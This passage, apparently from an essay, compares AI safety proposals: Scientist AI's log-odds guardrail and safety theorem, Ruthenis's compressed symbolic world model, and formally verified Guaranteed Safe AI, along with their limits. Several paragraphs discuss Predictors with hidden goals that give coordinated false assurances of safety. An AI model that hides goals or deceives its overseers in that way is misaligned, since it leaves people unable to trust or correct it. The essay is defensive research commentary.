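The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If giving an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3. If it raises the chance from 50% to 60%, they rise by only 0.4, although the chance of harm grows by 10 percentage points rather than 0.9. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second. It therefore suits rare disasters better than situations that are already dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where silence carries risks need a separate analysis.

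Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped, before training, by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

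The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. Its value for safety depends on R and C being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. They limit their argument to harms that would require many mutually consistent false assurances of safety. They reason that few Predictors would give such answers by accident, and that training doesn't directly favour those Predictors because it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it answers.

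LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as an extremely small chance of danger under clearly stated conditions. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. So far, the labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that frontier language models assign follow the law of total probability without special training. Earlier work found that these probabilities violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement being true and being false add up to 1.

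### A world model with no agent

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes a process that would turn a large, varied dataset into a symbolic world model. He wants the model to contain the knowledge needed to deal with dangerous AI, such as a full method for interpreting neural networks or a solution to alignment. People would read the model rather than run a planner on it, and he compares the effort to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

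He expects compression to produce such a model. Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 rooms with lava, and explaining what lava does takes 100 characters. Repeating the explanation for every room takes 100,000 characters, while defining "lava" once and then using the four-letter word takes about 4,100. The shortest description of the whole dataset would store each shared pattern only once, in a hierarchy of concepts.

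Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people already know, such as Python. The process might get a shorter result by inventing a better language, but it would first have to define that language in Python. Including a neural network would make the definition long, because every parameter would add to its length. He therefore expects the shortest definitions to be chains of simple steps that a person could follow one at a time.

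The argument depends on the world having such a structure, which most possible worlds don't. Even if our world does, the shortest code may be hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some of this "code-golfing". In the experiments on human readers, newly defined concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, which suggests a further difficulty.

The agenda is still theoretical, and Ruthenis divides it into three problems:

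| Problem | Status according to Ruthenis in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Find the high-level concept that a set of low-level measurements has in common | The theory is well developed |
| Recognise the same concept when it appears in different data | He has a clear idea of the problem but no formal version |
| Sort raw data into sets that show the same structure | He has only preliminary ideas |

The last two problems are hard to separate, because learning a concept takes many examples of it, and finding examples is easier for someone who already has the concept. John Wentworth, who argued that readable names don't make a model interpretable, is working on the first problem with David Lorell.

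Ruthenis also sees serious safety risks even without an agent. The process that builds the powerful model might develop goals of its own, or the model might contain simulations of dangerous agents. He is cautiously optimistic about avoiding these risks but says he may cut back the agenda if avoiding them proves too hard.

The three proposals assume different things about what is possible:

| | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI | Standalone world model |
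|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model covers every effect that matters to the specification, if necessary by exaggerating what could happen | The data reveal the important dangers, and the Predictor's estimates are close to the best possible | Compression finds the world's real structure |
| Scale | Software can prove properties of realistic models | One network can handle a vast range of statements | The process can find a short description with an affordable amount of computation |
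| Human understanding | Experts can audit the model and the specification | People can check the reasons given for an answer | People can learn the model one step at a time |

### A proof covers only the model

A system can be unsafe even if its safety proof is valid, because the proof applies only to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point to formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. This is another example of the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

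Their first reply is that the model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose nobody knows how often the agent slips, but 20 trips without a slip suggest that the rate is at most 14%. The verifier can then assume a rate of 14% and reject the direct route. This works only if someone has already considered that the agent might slip.

They also show how to allow for unknown errors. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For that probability to be 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000. Establishing such a low error rate from recordings, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 300,000 error-free steps, all typical of what the agent will face. This is unrealistic for most systems in unfamiliar surroundings.

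Another reply is to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the agent runs, and to hand control to a simple backup system when they disagree. This helps when errors show up early. In the two-room world, however, a missing slip rule might go undetected until the agent slips into the lava.

The most convincing defence of these proposals is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with an explicit world model a regulator can at least read those assumptions and dispute them. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an implicit one, but it doesn't show that any particular guarantee is strong enough.

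Scientist AI has the same limitation. Its theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

### Models too large to audit

Many serious risks involve people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest using a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. For the guard who sometimes shuts the door, the model would allow the door to shut at any moment, and the verifier would have to check every case. It could still prove that the agent stays out of the lava, but not that the agent reaches the goal, because the guard might never let it through.

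Leaving people's behaviour unrestricted keeps the world model short but can make the verifier too strict. If a model of medical advice allowed patients to do anything, they could take ten times the prescribed dose, so the verifier would reject almost every prescription. To avoid this, someone has to decide which behaviours are realistic, and adding those limits makes the model longer.

Biology raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that refuses to make dangerous DNA sequences, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

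Proponents of these proposals also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's own model might be a neural network that nobody can audit.

Ruthenis answers the objection about size by comparing the world model to human thought. People understand a body through its organs and an organ through its cells, without holding all the details in mind at once. He takes this as proof that a rich world model can be understandable, but concedes that parts of people's own models may be accessible only to intuition. Using one's own model is also different from reading someone else's. A hierarchy like this would help a reader find what the model predicts about one subject, but it would help less with checking the whole model for dangerous omissions.

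Ammann proposes better tools, with AI writing the models and proofs and software directing people to hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people audit, so it is a serious concern that people have done poorly when checking short formal specifications without such tools. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which would not establish whether the model is true.

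### Too little pressure or too much

Another objection is that there may be no good way to push a learning system towards a readable form, because weak pressure leaves the result almost as opaque as before and strong pressure prevents the system from learning what it needs.

The length penalty that Pasula and colleagues used for their rule sets can be set too low or too high. With no penalty, a learner can simply memorise its recordings. At their setting of 0.5 points per condition or effect, the learner lists even a single recorded slip as a separate outcome. Above about 2.3 points, it would leave the slip in the noise outcome, and someone reading the rules would not see the danger. A wide range of settings works in this small example, but nobody knows whether the same is true of a model of society.

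Ruthenis accepts that strong pressure for readability severely impairs learning if the system has to search through symbolic models directly. He thinks this is why earlier symbolic methods failed, and that making such a search practical would mean building something like a neural network again. He replies that only the final output has to be symbolic. He also expects the conflict between readability and performance to disappear if the world's real structure is also the easiest for people to read. Both replies depend on a process he hasn't yet designed.

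Bengio and colleagues require less of the system, since the Predictor remains a neural network and only its explanations have to be in words. However, the network may contain beliefs that its explanations can't or don't express. They argue that a hidden goal would either show up in the explanations or require a long series of coordinated errors, which training makes unlikely. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem of finding out what a network has learned.
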